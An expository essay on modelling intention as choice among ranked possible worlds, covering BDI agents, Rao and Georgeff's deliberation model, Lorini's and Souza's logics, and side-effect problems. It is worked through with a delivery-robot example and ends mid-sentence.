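# Intention as choice among ranked possible worlds

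## Possible worlds, desirability orderings and belief-desire-intention agents

An intention is a settled aim. A person who intends to take the early train no longer asks whether to take it; she sets an alarm and turns down a late dinner. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have modelled intention in many ways, and one family of models explains it by ranking and choice. An agent ranks the ways things could go by its own standards, chooses among the best it can reach, and intends what that choice commits it to. Rao and Georgeff's *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), an early version from computer science, represents the future as a branching tree. The agent starts with the paths it believes possible, narrows them to those it desires, and then narrows those to the ones it commits itself to achieving.

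### Worlds and menus

A possible world is a complete description of one way things could be or could go. Any two worlds differ somewhere, and only one of them can come about, so ranking them is less ambiguous than ranking ordinary wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who prefers having a dog to having a cat. She may already have a cat, or she may be able to have both, and her statement means something different in each case. Complete descriptions would remove this ambiguity by specifying which pets she has. Logicians who derive preferences like hers from preferences between mutually exclusive alternatives therefore mostly start by ranking worlds.

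Completeness is relative to what the agent cares about. The course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires outcomes to specify everything that matters to the agent, and uses two arrested partners to show why. If one prisoner cares only about her own years in jail, the table can list just those, and confessing is the better act whatever her partner does. If she also cares about her partner, the table has to list his sentence too, and silence may be better. Some logicians argue for alternatives smaller than full worlds, which cover only the aspects under consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this proposal with Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality.

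The menu is the set of worlds or options open to the agent when it chooses. A closed road or a flat battery removes worlds from the menu without making them less desirable.

### A robot with eight worlds

A delivery robot is starting its shift. Three yes-or-no facts matter: whether it delivers a parcel (d), whether it recharges (c) and whether it avoids the toll road (t). Delivery is worth 5, recharging 3 and avoiding the toll road 1. If the robot both delivers and recharges, the total is reduced by 4 because recharging makes the parcel late. The three facts give eight possible worlds, which are small in Simon's sense because they leave out details such as the weather and the colour of the parcel. The sign ¬ means "not".

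| World | Facts | Sum | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | d, ¬c, t | 5 + 1 | 6 |
| w2 | d, c, t | 5 + 3 + 1 − 4 | 5 |
| w3 | d, ¬c, ¬t | 5 | 5 |
| w4 | d, c, ¬t | 5 + 3 − 4 | 4 |
| w5 | ¬d, c, t | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| w6 | ¬d, c, ¬t | 3 | 3 |
| w7 | ¬d, ¬c, t | 1 | 1 |
| w8 | ¬d, ¬c, ¬t | 0 | 0 |

The best world is w1, in which the robot delivers the parcel by the free road and does not recharge. Two worlds tie at 5 and two at 4. Recharging adds 3 to the total if the robot makes no delivery and subtracts 1 if it does, so whether recharging is desirable depends on what else happens in that world.

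### Orderings and the numbers that represent them

A desirability ordering ranks worlds by the agent's own standards. Its basic relation is "at least as desirable as", written ≽. World x is strictly better than y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y but not y ≽ x; the two tie (x ~ y) when both hold. An ordering is complete if, for any two worlds x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. The standard theory of rational choice assumes both properties.

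Both are open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a classic case against transitivity involving a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person who dislikes sugar is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents to swap A for C, ten more to swap C for B, and so on without end. The argument also assumes that, however much she has already paid, each swap is still worth some sum of money to her. The robot's ordering comes from numbers, so neither difficulty arises for it.

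A partial ordering drops completeness, so some pairs of worlds have no ranking, not even a tie. (Mathematicians often reserve the name for orderings that also rule out ties between distinct items.) Lists of wishes naturally produce such orderings. Van Rooy's *Some analyses of pro-attitudes* adopts a rule from earlier work in semantics that x is at least as desirable as y if x makes true every desired proposition that y makes true. If the robot's list is d, c and t, then w1 and w5 have no ranking, because of the two, only w1 contains the delivery and only w5 contains the recharge. The rule also ranks w2 highest because all three wishes hold there, although its utility is only 5. The list doesn't record that delivery and recharging interfere with each other.

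A utility function u assigns a number to each world so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Such a function always exists if the set of worlds is finite and the ordering is complete and transitive. For example, u(x) can be the number of worlds that x is at least as desirable as. These numbers are ordinal, which means that any other numbers in the same order would serve equally well.

An ordering of worlds is not enough when the agent does not know which world an act will lead to. The usual rule then is to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's degree of belief that it will occur. Suppose that the toll road leads to w3 for certain, with utility 5, while the free road leads to w1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise turns out to be blocked, so that the robot comes home with the parcel (w7). The free road has an expected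 utility of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5, so the toll road is the better choice. If the utility of w1 is raised from 6 to 10, the order of the eight worlds stays the same, but the free road's expected utility rises to 7.3 and it becomes the better choice. Choices under uncertainty therefore require cardinal utilities, in which the distances between values represent strength of preference. In the plain version of the example, each plan leads to one known world, and the order is enough.

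### Choosing from a menu

A choice function C takes any menu S of worlds and returns a subset C(S), which is nonempty whenever S is. The members of C(S), called the chosen worlds, are those the agent would accept. If there are several, something other than the ordering must determine which one the agent pursues.

If all eight worlds are open, the robot's choice function returns w1 alone. If the free road closes, every world with t drops out, leaving w3, w4, w6 and w8, and the function returns w3. If instead the robot cannot reach the customer by the free road without charging its battery, only w1 drops out, and the function returns both w2 and w3.

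In these cases the robot takes the best members of the menu, those at least as desirable as every other member. A weaker rule returns the unbeaten members, those for which the menu contains nothing strictly better. The two rules agree when the ordering is complete but can give different results when it is partial, as the wish-list ordering shows once w2 is off the menu. Three worlds are then unbeaten (w1, w4 and w5, each with two wishes out of three), but none is best, because none is at least as desirable as the other two. "Take the best" therefore returns nothing and fails to be a choice function, while "take the unbeaten" still works. Both rules fail if the ordering runs in a circle, because every world in the circle then has another world ranked above it.

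The economist Amartya Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. He considers maximality sufficient for reasoned choice. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) describes a man, Ashraf, who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After careful thought, Ashraf may be unable to say that either rescue is at least as good as the other. He can still see that each is better than letting something far worse happen, and he has good reason to choose one of the two. Sen argues that anyone who insists that y must be at least as good as x whenever x is not better than y has to justify that requirement. Its convenience for decision-making does not justify it, since a maximal option is enough for a decision. He also does not think the difficulty comes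 from the lack of a common unit, since someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without one.

Behaviourists and mentalists disagree about what the ordering is. Behaviourists think it only summarises a pattern of choices, while mentalists think it is a state of mind that lies behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists distinguish humans, who have such states, from machines and institutions, which only behave in ways that can be interpreted as choosing by a ranking. The formal definitions fit the robot on either view.

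### Beliefs, desires and intentions

So far the agent has views about what is possible and a ranking of what is desirable. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that an account of practical reasoning also needs intentions. In *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) describe his theory, in which beliefs concern how the world is, while desires and intentions are both "pro-attitudes", which move an agent towards an action. A desire can influence what the agent does, but an intention controls it. Someone who merely wishes to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow may do nothing about it, while someone who intends to do so packs a laptop and cancels other plans.

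Agents also tend not to reconsider their intentions, which shape their later reasoning. Once the lecturer has decided to drive to Amsterdam, train timetables are no longer worth her attention. A person can reasonably desire two things that she knows are incompatible, but it is irrational for her to intend both, according to the usual norm as stated in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020).

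Bratman concluded that intention does not reduce to belief and desire. The account of intention as choice among ranked worlds comes close to such a reduction, since it uses only a set of possibilities, a ranking and a rule for choosing among them. His objection therefore bears directly on this account, especially when an agent has to maintain an intention over time.

Computer scientists turned Bratman's theory into a design for programs. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* begins its history with his 1987 work and the Procedural Reasoning System, an implementation that Georgeff and Amy Lansky published the same year. The term "BDI", for belief, desire and intention, has since acquired several meanings, and *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) distinguishes between the philosophical theory, the logics that formalize it and the software that implements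 it.

A BDI architecture represents beliefs, desires and intentions as separate components. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as the agent's information about its surroundings, desires as its objectives and their priorities, and intentions as its currently chosen course of action. They illustrate the link with possible worlds using an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport, in which a separate program, or agent, handles each arriving aircraft. The agent has one world it believes possible for each wind speed that might occur at a point on the route, and each world branches into the available flight paths. Removing the paths that miss the desired arrival time leaves the desired worlds. Keeping only the best remaining paths, judged by fuel use and similar criteria, leaves the intended worlds.

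The program runs in a cycle in which the agent updates its beliefs, generates options, deliberates, plans and acts. Suppose the delivery robot learns that a parcel has arrived. It records this and lists its options, which are to deliver by the free road, deliver by the toll road, or recharge first. After deliberating, it adopts delivery by the free road as an intention. To carry this out, it draws on a library of ready-made plans, each with a triggering event, a condition under which the plan is usable, and a body of steps or subgoals. It performs the next step and takes in any new events. Before the cycle starts again, it drops the aims it has achieved and those that have become impossible. Any ranking happens during deliberation, but the cycle does not require the agent to rank whole worlds.

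### Why limited agents are a problem

Eight worlds fit in a small table, but a real agent has to deal with far more than three facts, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of worlds. The agent usually can't avoid this work by ranking the facts one at a time, because facts can interact, as delivery and recharging do. According to Meyer and colleagues, Bratman's reason for stored intentions is that the agent normally lacks the time to compute, at every moment, the best plan given its beliefs and desires.

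The world can also change while the agent calculates. In air traffic, the wind can change while a landing sequence is being computed, and again while the aircraft fly it. Decision theory, as Rao and Georgeff describe it, requires a new calculation after every change, while a conventional program would run to the end without checking for changes. They reject both approaches because constant recalculation uses up time better spent acting, and blind execution risks pursuing a plan that no longer works. They propose storing the chosen course as an intention and limiting how often the agent reconsiders it.

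Agents must also make some choices before they finish the ranking. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability". In the old story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot work out which is better. One may well be better, but the ass could know that either is better than starving.

However, a single decision does not require the whole ordering. A person who knows that she prefers A to each of B, C, D and E can leave those four unranked. Hansson builds on this point in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, arguing that if comparisons take effort, a preference relation meant to guide one choice needs far less than completeness and transitivity. Likewise, the robot does not need to rank w2 to w8 as long as w1 is available and the robot knows that w1 is the best. It must still find that out, and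 the definitions of an ordering and a choice function include no method for doing so.

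## Defining intention by the best worlds an agent can reach

The simplest account of intention as choice among ranked worlds has four premises:

1. The agent has a menu S, which contains the worlds it believes it can bring about.
2. A desirability ordering ≽ ranks the worlds in S.
3. The choice function returns the top of the menu: C(S) = {x ∈ S : x ≽ y for every y in S}.
4. The agent intends p if and only if p is true in every world in C(S).

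Here p is any proposition that is true in some worlds and false in others, such as "the robot delivers the parcel". The menu depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be false. If the free road has closed and the robot doesn't know, w1 is still on its menu and it still intends to deliver by that road. It cannot intend to use a road it doesn't know about.

When the robot can reach all eight worlds, it chooses w1. It therefore intends to deliver the parcel, avoid the toll road, and not recharge. When it learns that the free road is closed, it chooses w3 and intends to take the toll road. Avoiding the toll road still adds 1 to the value of any world, so only the robot's intention has changed, not its desires.

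If only w1 is missing from the menu, the robot chooses both w2 and w3. It delivers in both, so it intends to deliver. It recharges and avoids the toll road in w2 but does neither in w3, so it has no intention either way about recharging or about the toll road. It does intend that it recharge if and only if it avoids the toll road, because that is true in both worlds.

When the menu is finite and the ordering is complete, a quicker test is to compare the best world on the menu in which p is true with the best in which p is false. The agent intends p exactly when the p-world is strictly better, or when p is true in every world on the menu. On the full menu, the robot's best world with a delivery has utility 6 and its best without one has utility 4, so it intends a delivery. Its best world with a recharge has utility 5 and its best without one has utility 6, so it intends not to recharge.

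If the menu is finite and non-empty and the ordering is complete and transitive, C(S) contains at least one world. Since p and not-p can't both hold in the same world, the agent never intends both. An agent that intends p and intends q also intends the two together, and believes it can bring about a world that contains both. This makes it impossible to break the norm against intending incompatible things, so the definition cannot describe someone who has absent-mindedly arranged to be in two cities on the same evening. The definition also counts as intended everything else that holds in all the best worlds, including the wear on the robot's tyres, as discussed in the next section.

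### From belief worlds to intention worlds

Rao and Georgeff's *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* adds time and probability to this picture. Each of their worlds is a tree with a single past and a branching future. The branches are the courses of action the agent can choose, so a single path through a tree is a possible world in the sense used so far. The agent considers several trees because it does not know which one is actual.

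The model moves from beliefs to intentions in four steps:

1. The agent has a set of belief worlds, which are the trees it considers possible, and assigns each a probability. The probabilities add up to 1.
2. In every belief world, the agent removes the branches it does not think worth pursuing. The remaining trees are its goal worlds, and a payoff function assigns a number to each path in them.
3. The agent applies a decision rule to the probabilities and payoffs to find the best plan or plans.
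4. It removes all the other branches. The trees that are left are its intention worlds, and the agent intends whatever is true in all of them.

A condition called strong realism links the three sets. Every belief world must contain a goal world, and every goal world must contain an intention world. Each intention world must come from a goal world, and each goal world from a belief world. An agent can therefore intend only options that it has as goals and believes to be available. The condition also rules out a form of wishful thinking. The agent may remove a branch it dislikes, but it may not remove a whole tree just because the tree contains bad luck.

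The probabilities and payoffs come from a decision tree, a standard diagram whose nodes are either the agent's choices or chance events. Rao and Georgeff copy the tree once for each possible result of a chance node, such as a favourable opinion poll, fixing that result and removing the node. They repeat this until no chance nodes remain. Each finished copy contains only choices and becomes one goal world. The probability of that goal world, and of the belief world it belongs to, is the product of the probabilities of the results fixed along the way.

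### Phil and the opinion poll

Their example is Phil, a member of the House of Representatives who is thinking of running for the Senate. He believes he can stand for the House again, stand for the Senate or retire. He does not take retirement seriously, so it appears in his belief worlds but not in his goal worlds. He is sure to keep his House seat if he stands for it. Before deciding, he can commission a poll on whether voters approve of the switch.

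He cannot control whether the poll result is yes or whether he would win the Senate seat. The combinations of these outcomes give four belief worlds. The probability that the poll result is yes is 0.42. The payoffs are 300 for winning the Senate seat, 200 for the House seat and 100 for running for the Senate and losing.

Rao and Georgeff apply two decision rules to the same tree. One of them, maximin, judges each option by its worst possible result. Standing for the Senate could bring Phil only 100, while standing for the House is sure to bring 200, so he should stand for the House. A poll cannot change this, because he could lose the Senate race whatever the poll's result. Maximin therefore selects two equally good plans, standing for the House without a poll and standing for it after one. Phil intends to stand for the House because both plans include it, but he has no intention about polling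 because only one plan includes a poll.

Maximising expected value gives a different answer. If Phil's chance of winning the Senate seat is q, standing for the Senate is worth 300q + 100(1 − q) = 100 + 200q. This is more than 200, the value of standing for the House, exactly when q is above one half. Phil maximises expected value by commissioning the poll, then standing for the Senate if the answer is yes and for the House if it is no, so his chance of winning the Senate seat must be above one half after a yes and below it after a no.

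Suppose, for illustration, that his chance of winning after a yes is 0.75. Standing for the Senate is then worth 250, and the whole plan is worth 0.42 × 250 + 0.58 × 200 = 221, which is 21 more than standing for the House without a poll.

Phil has the same beliefs, options and payoffs in both cases, but under maximin he intends unconditionally to stand for the House, while under expected value his intention depends on the poll. When chance is involved, an agent's ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what it intends, so Rao and Georgeff attach the name of the decision rule to the intention operator. They also prove that whenever the rule selects a plan from the decision tree, the agent in the corresponding possible-worlds model intends to keep that plan open. They cannot prove that the agent intends to carry it out, because the rule may select several plans, as maximin does for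 Phil.

### Ordering worlds by plausibility and desirability

Other logicians use two orderings of worlds instead of numbers. In *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994), Craig Boutilier orders worlds by how normal they are and, separately, by how much the agent prefers them. His formula I(q | p) is true when q holds in the most preferred worlds where p is true. I(¬c | d) is true for the robot because its best world with a delivery is w1. I(c | ¬d) is also true because the robot's best world without a delivery is w5. The two formulas capture the interaction between delivering and recharging, which is absent from a plain list of wishes.

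Boutilier first lets the agent assume whatever holds in the most normal worlds compatible with its knowledge. The agent's goals are then the propositions it can control that hold in the best worlds fitting those assumptions. Fine weather is not a goal, even if it holds in every best world, because the agent cannot control it.

Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, also orders worlds by plausibility and desirability, and keeps the two independent so that an agent doesn't come to believe things because it wants them. An agent believes p when p holds in all the most plausible worlds. One might expect it to desire p when p holds in all the most desirable worlds, but Lorini defines desire from the bottom of the ordering. An agent desires p when none of its least desirable worlds is a p-world:

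Worst ∩ ‖p‖ = ∅

where ‖p‖ is the set of worlds in which p is true. The robot's only worst world is w8, where it neither delivers, recharges nor avoids the toll road, so it desires to do each of these things. It also desires to recharge and take the toll road, because any proposition that implies a desired one is desired too. To block this inference, Lorini defines strong desire, which requires every p-world to be strictly better than every world without p. The robot does not strongly desire even to deliver, because w4, in which it delivers, ties with w5, in which it does not.

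Lorini also defines two ways of preferring p to not-p. An optimistic agent compares the best worlds where p is true with the best worlds where p is false, and a pessimistic agent compares the worst. The results for the robot are as follows.

| Attitude | Deliver | Recharge | Avoid toll road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong desire | no | no | no |
| Optimistic preference | yes | no | yes |
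| Pessimistic preference | yes | yes | yes |

Optimistic preference matches what the robot intends on the full menu, because it uses the same comparison as the earlier quick test. Pessimistic preference matches desire here, and Lorini proves that the two always agree if there is a least desirable world. The pessimist prefers recharging because the worst world with a recharge has utility 3 and the worst without one has utility 0.

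Another variant, realistic preference, compares only the most plausible worlds. If those are exactly the worlds the agent can reach, optimistic realistic preference for p is equivalent to intending p under the simple definition. But the most plausible worlds usually differ from the reachable ones. If the sun shines in all of an agent's most plausible worlds, the agent counts as realistically preferring sunshine, even though it cannot make the sun shine.

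In an extension for games, Lorini therefore adds a function for each agent that maps every world to the action the agent performs there. He calls it a choice function, but it takes a world and returns an action, whereas C takes a menu and returns its acceptable members. A rational agent performs an action only if, by its realistic preference, doing so is at least as good as not doing so. It follows that the action is at least as good as each alternative.

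His example is two vehicles that meet at a crossroads, where each wants to avoid both a delay and a collision. For optimists and pessimists alike, the best response is to continue if the other vehicle stops and to stop if it continues.

### Requiring an adopted plan

A person may think that the best world open to her is one in which she speaks Portuguese and yet have no plan to learn it. On the simple definition she intends to speak it. Souza, Moreira and Vieira (2019), in *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic*, avoid this result by adding conditions that they take from Bratman. They first define when an intention is admissible:

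AdmInt(p) = G(p) ∧ E(p) ∧ ¬B(p)

G(p) means that p holds in all the most desirable worlds, E(p) that p holds in at least one world the agent considers possible, and ¬B(p) that the agent does not already believe p. They then define intention itself:

Int(p) = AdmInt(p) ∧ there is a plan α such that Iα ∧ B(pre(α) ∧ [α]p)

Iα means that the agent has adopted plan α. The rest of the formula means that the agent believes that the plan's preconditions hold and that p will be true after it carries out the plan. Plans come from a fixed library that lists each plan's preconditions and effects. The logic thus distinguishes an intention to do something, which is an adopted plan, from an intention that something be the case.

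Suppose the robot is starting its shift and believes it is in w7, with the parcel on board, the battery uncharged and the toll road unused. It has adopted a plan whose precondition is an undelivered parcel and whose effect is a delivered one. Its most desirable world is w1, so G holds for delivering the parcel, not recharging and avoiding the toll road. The robot already believes that it has not recharged or used the toll road, so not recharging and avoiding the toll road are not admissible intentions. It intends only that the parcel be delivered, which is closer to what an ordinary speaker would report than the simple definition's three intentions.

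The condition E(p) is redundant here because these models always include some most desirable worlds among those the agent considers possible, so any p that satisfies G(p) also satisfies E(p). The choice of which worlds to rank has more effect. Souza and colleagues look for the most desirable worlds among all those the agent considers possible, whether or not any of its plans can reach them. Suppose the robot considers w1 possible, but its only workable plan is to deliver by the toll road. It can then intend the delivery but not the use of the toll road, because it does not use the toll road in w1. If the library lists use of the toll road among the plan's effects, the robot's state of mind is incoherent by Souza and colleagues' standard, which requires the combined effects of each adopted plan to be an admissible intention. The simple definition handles this case more easily because it removes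 unreachable worlds before looking for the best.

The set of adopted plans is also a basic component of the model. The ordering limits which plans an agent can coherently adopt, but it does not determine which ones the agent has adopted. This is consistent with Bratman's view that an agent's intentions do not follow from its beliefs and desires alone.

### Ranking policies and strategies

The definitions so far rely on knowing what the agent believes and prefers. An investigator who is examining a trained driving program after an accident may know neither. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, defines evidence of intention from behaviour alone. He models the surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and the agent as a policy π that assigns an action to each state. The policy shows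 evidence of intending to reach a set of states T, starting from state s, if no comparable policy is more likely to reach it:

P_π(reach T from s) = P_max(reach T from s)

He treats meeting the condition only as evidence of intention because a policy that chose its actions at random might meet it by luck. The formula ranks policies separately for each goal under test but doesn't rank the goals themselves, so one policy may show evidence of intending several goals.

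The condition is strict, as the robot's two routes show. The toll road is certain to lead to a delivery, the free road leads to one with probability 0.7, and staying at the depot never does. A robot that takes the free road therefore fails the test for intending to deliver, because the toll road would have given it a better chance. It passes the test for intending to avoid the toll road. Cano Córdoba recognises that an agent may fall short of the best policy for a goal it really does have. Its training may have stopped early, it may be balancing one goal against others, or its model of the surroundings may be slightly wrong. He therefore also defines a graded measure, the intention quotient:

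ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_min is the probability of reaching T under the policy least likely to reach it. The quotient is 0 for that policy and 1 for the policy most likely to reach T. For the robot on the free road, the quotient for delivery is (0.7 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.7.

The denominator, P_max − P_min, is called agency and measures how much the agent's behaviour can affect the result. If a car will hit a wall whatever it does, its agency is zero and the quotient is undefined. This is reasonable because an investigator can't infer what the car was aiming at from a crash it couldn't avoid. To combine several moments in a journey, Cano Córdoba weights each quotient by the agency at that moment.

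Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, works with strategies. A strategy π leaves open a set π* of complete histories, because other agents and chance also affect what happens. An agent A plans p when p comes about in every history that its plans leave open:

A plans p if and only if p holds in every K ∈ S_A(I_A)*

Here I_A is the agent's information, S_A(I_A) is the state of its plans given that information, and the star again stands for the set of histories left open. As in the simple definition, p must hold in every member of a set, but here the set does not depend on an ordering. Werner notes that this sense of intending is neutral about the agent's beliefs and desires.

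Utility comes in through his account of ability. An agent can bring about p at utility u if it has a strategy that forces p and u is the lowest utility that p has for the agent in any history the strategy leaves open:

u = min over H ∈ π* of U_A(p, H)

An agent that follows the strategy will get at least this much utility. If we take the utility of a delivery to be that of the whole world it occurs in, the robot can deliver at utility 5, because the toll road forces a delivery and leads to w3. The free road does not make the robot able to deliver, however likely it is to be open, because it might be blocked. Werner also defines an optimistic version that uses the maximum instead of the minimum, and probabilistic versions in which a strategy only has to make p likely.

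His work also makes the idea of a menu more precise by separating the strategies that exist in principle from those an agent can produce. For example, there may be a strategy that would let a chess player called Boris beat a grandmaster, but Boris has no idea how to find it. The simple definition needs the narrower set, since it refers to what the agent believes it can bring about. Abilities also depend on other people. In Werner's example, Henry can meet Sue at a chess match because he knows she plans to be there at ten, but Sue would stay away if she knew what he was planning.

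### Chosen worlds without an ordering

The best-known logic of intention, from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 paper *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, does not rank worlds. It gives each agent a set of chosen worlds at each moment, and the agent has p as a goal if and only if p holds in all of them. The chosen worlds must be compatible with the agent's beliefs, so it cannot choose a world it thinks impossible. An intention is a goal that meets further conditions, mainly about when the agent may give it up. The chosen worlds are primitive, so the logic is the same whether the agent selected them by ranking, by habit or at random.

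As long as the menu is fixed, an ordering adds nothing to a set of chosen worlds, because any such set becomes the top of an ordering if its members are ranked equal first and all other worlds equal second. The two approaches differ when the menu changes. If the robot's only chosen world is w1 and the free road closes, Cohen and Levesque's logic gives no reason for it to move to w3 rather than to w8, in which it achieves nothing, whereas the desirability ordering selects w3. However, a primitive set of chosen worlds can describe agents such as Sen's Ashraf, who chooses one rescue over another without ranking them.

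Werner makes a related complaint about Rao and Georgeff's logic, in which a primitive relation links each moment to the agent's intention worlds. He thinks such relations give little insight into how intentions depend on plans and information. The deliberation model partly addresses this complaint because it derives the intention worlds by applying a decision rule to probabilities and payoffs.

### The best world and the nearest world

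The choice function is easy to confuse with the selection function, which Robert Stalnaker introduced in the 1960s to explain conditionals such as "If the robot had delivered the parcel, it would have been late". The selection function takes a proposition p and a world w and returns the world most like w in which p is true. A conditional whose first half is p is true at w if its second half is true in the world returned.

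Suppose the robot spent its shift charging and avoided the toll road, so the actual world is w5. If we measure likeness by how many of the three facts agree, the nearest world with a delivery is w2, which differs from w5 only in having a delivery. In w2 the robot also recharges, and the parcel is late, so the conditional is true. But the best world with a delivery is w1, in which the robot does not recharge and the parcel is on time. A choice function applied to the four worlds with a delivery returns w1 whichever world is actual.

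If p is already true, the nearest p-world is the actual one, however bad it is. A selection function also applies to matters outside anyone's control, such as what would have happened if it had snowed, so it doesn't involve a set of options.

A theory of choice can use the selection function to identify the world that would result from each act, and the choice function to pick the best of those worlds. This works well if the agent knows which world is actual. Otherwise, the same act may lead to a good world or a bad one, and the agent has to compare acts in some other way.

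### Why ranking worlds does not rank actions

If the free road may be blocked, an ordering of worlds is not enough to decide which road the robot should take. The free road could lead to w1 or w7, while the toll road leads to w3, which ranks between them.

The ordering of worlds is sometimes enough to choose between two acts. If every possible result of one act is better than every possible result of the other, the agent should prefer the first act on any reasonable rule. For example, an act that might lead to w1 or w3 is better than one that is sure to lead to w4. The robot's two roads do not fit this pattern. An optimist who compares their best results takes the free road, while a pessimist who compares their worst results takes the toll road.

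If the robot compares the roads by expected utility and the free road is open with probability r, taking the free road is worth 6r + (1 − r) = 1 + 5r, which is more than 5 only when r is above 0.8. A plausibility ordering cannot express this threshold. It can rank an open road as more plausible than a blocked one, but the ranking is the same whether r is 0.7 or 0.99. In both cases, an agent that compares only the most plausible worlds, as in Lorini's realistic preference, ignores the possible blockage and takes the free road.

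The simple definition fails in a similar way if S contains every world that might result from some available act. The robot then chooses among w1, w3 and w7. It picks w1, so it intends to deliver by the free road, as though it could choose whether the road was open. But when r is 0.7, it does better on average by taking the toll road.

A natural repair is to rank acts by a decision rule and say that the agent intends whatever holds in every possible result of the act it chooses. The robot then takes the toll road, and it intends to take that road and to deliver the parcel. If the utility of w1 rises to 10, the free road becomes the better choice. The robot then delivers in w1 but not in w7, so under this definition it no longer intends to deliver, even though delivery is the reason it is making the trip.

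In Rao and Georgeff's model, strong realism likewise keeps the worlds in which Phil would lose the Senate race among his intention worlds, so after a favourable poll he intends to stand for the Senate but does not intend to win. Cano Córdoba's definition gives the more familiar answer that Phil's behaviour shows evidence of intending to win, even though he may lose, because standing after the favourable poll gives him the best chance of winning that he can get.

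## Side effects, ties and other hard cases for the definition

Under the simple definition, the delivery robot intends not to recharge, because it does not recharge in w1, its best world. Not recharging means skipping the charging stop, which the robot has a reason to do because the stop would make the parcel late. It also means ending the shift with an uncharged battery, which does the robot no good. The trip also wears its tyres. The uncharged battery and the worn tyres are side effects, because the robot expects its plan to cause them but does not aim at them. An ordinary speaker would deny that the robot intends either, but both are intentions under the simple definition.

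### How side effects become intentions

The fault does not lie in the robot's particular ranking. Suppose an agent intends p and believes that p always brings q with it, so that every p-world on its menu S is also a q-world. Then

C(S) ⊆ ‖p‖ and S ∩ ‖p‖ ⊆ ‖q‖, so C(S) ⊆ ‖q‖

and the agent intends q as well. The argument makes no use of desirability. It applies to any account on which an agent intends whatever holds throughout some set of worlds that it believes possible. Logicians call such an attitude closed under believed consequence.

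Beddor and Goldstein's *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* gives examples in which the definition counts too much as intended. The police intend to arrest whoever committed the murder. Arresting that person entails that there was a murder, but the police do not intend that there was one. John believes that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476, so it fell then in every world he thinks he can reach, and the definition implies that he intends it to have fallen then.

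However, an account cannot simply treat all the consequences of an intended outcome as unintended. Carol intends to get drunk, and she is certain that this requires buying alcohol and will give her a hangover. If she is rational, she intends to buy the alcohol, but she need not intend the hangover. A good repair to the definition has to count necessary means as intended without counting side effects, although Carol is equally sure of both.

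The best-known test case comes from ethics. A strategic bomber attacks a munitions factory to cut the enemy's supplies. He knows the blast will kill the civilians nearby and regrets their deaths. A terror bomber drops the same bomb in the same place to demoralise the enemy by killing the civilians. The common intuition is that only the terror bomber intends the deaths, and the doctrine of double effect treats this difference as morally important.

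If the two men have the same beliefs and both decide to bomb, they have the same chosen worlds, in which the factory is gone, the civilians are dead and the enemy is demoralised. A definition based only on chosen worlds therefore assigns them the same intentions. Their orderings differ, but the difference is in how they rank worlds that neither can reach. The strategic bomber would gladly accept a world in which the factory is destroyed and the civilians survive with their morale intact, while the terror bomber would see no point in it. To distinguish their intentions, a definition must use the ranking of these unreachable worlds or add something to the ordering.

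### Intention worlds outside the agent's beliefs

One early repair, in Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), keeps only half of strong realism, the condition that links the sets of belief, goal and intention worlds in the deliberation model. Every belief world must still contain a goal world, and every goal world must contain an intention world, but the agent may also have goal and intention worlds that are not inside any of its belief worlds.

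Their example is a patient who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts. One of her intention worlds can be a world in which the dentist fills the tooth and she feels nothing. She doesn't believe such a world is possible, but including it means that not all her intention worlds contain pain, so she doesn't intend the pain. Rao and Georgeff claim an advantage here over Cohen and Levesque's logic, in which the patient intends the pain unless at some later time she doubts that it will follow.

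Similarly, the robot does not intend the charging stop if it has an extra intention world in which it skips the stop and finds its battery full anyway. The strategic bomber does not intend the deaths if he has an extra world in which the factory is destroyed and nobody dies. But the conditions equally allow the terror bomber an extra world in which the enemy is demoralized and nobody dies, and then he does not intend the deaths either. The logic is consistent with the right answers for both bombers but does not determine them.

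Requiring only overlap between intention worlds and belief worlds also means that an agent need not intend the necessary means to its ends. The patient may have an intention world in which her tooth is filled without a visit to the dentist, so she can intend the filling and not the visit. Beddor and Goldstein present this as a general dilemma. If intention worlds must lie within the belief worlds, the agent intends every side effect it foresees, and if the two sets need only overlap, it no longer has to intend the means. Overlap raises a further problem for an account based on choice, since the intention worlds outside the belief worlds cannot come from a menu of worlds that the agent believes it can bring about.

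### Adding a decision problem

Beddor and Goldstein keep the intention worlds inside the belief worlds and add a second condition. An agent forms intentions while settling what to do, and they model that question as a decision problem, which divides the relevant worlds into cells, one for each course of action under consideration. A proposition is defined on the problem if it is equivalent, within the relevant worlds, to one cell or to several cells taken together. An agent intends p if and only if

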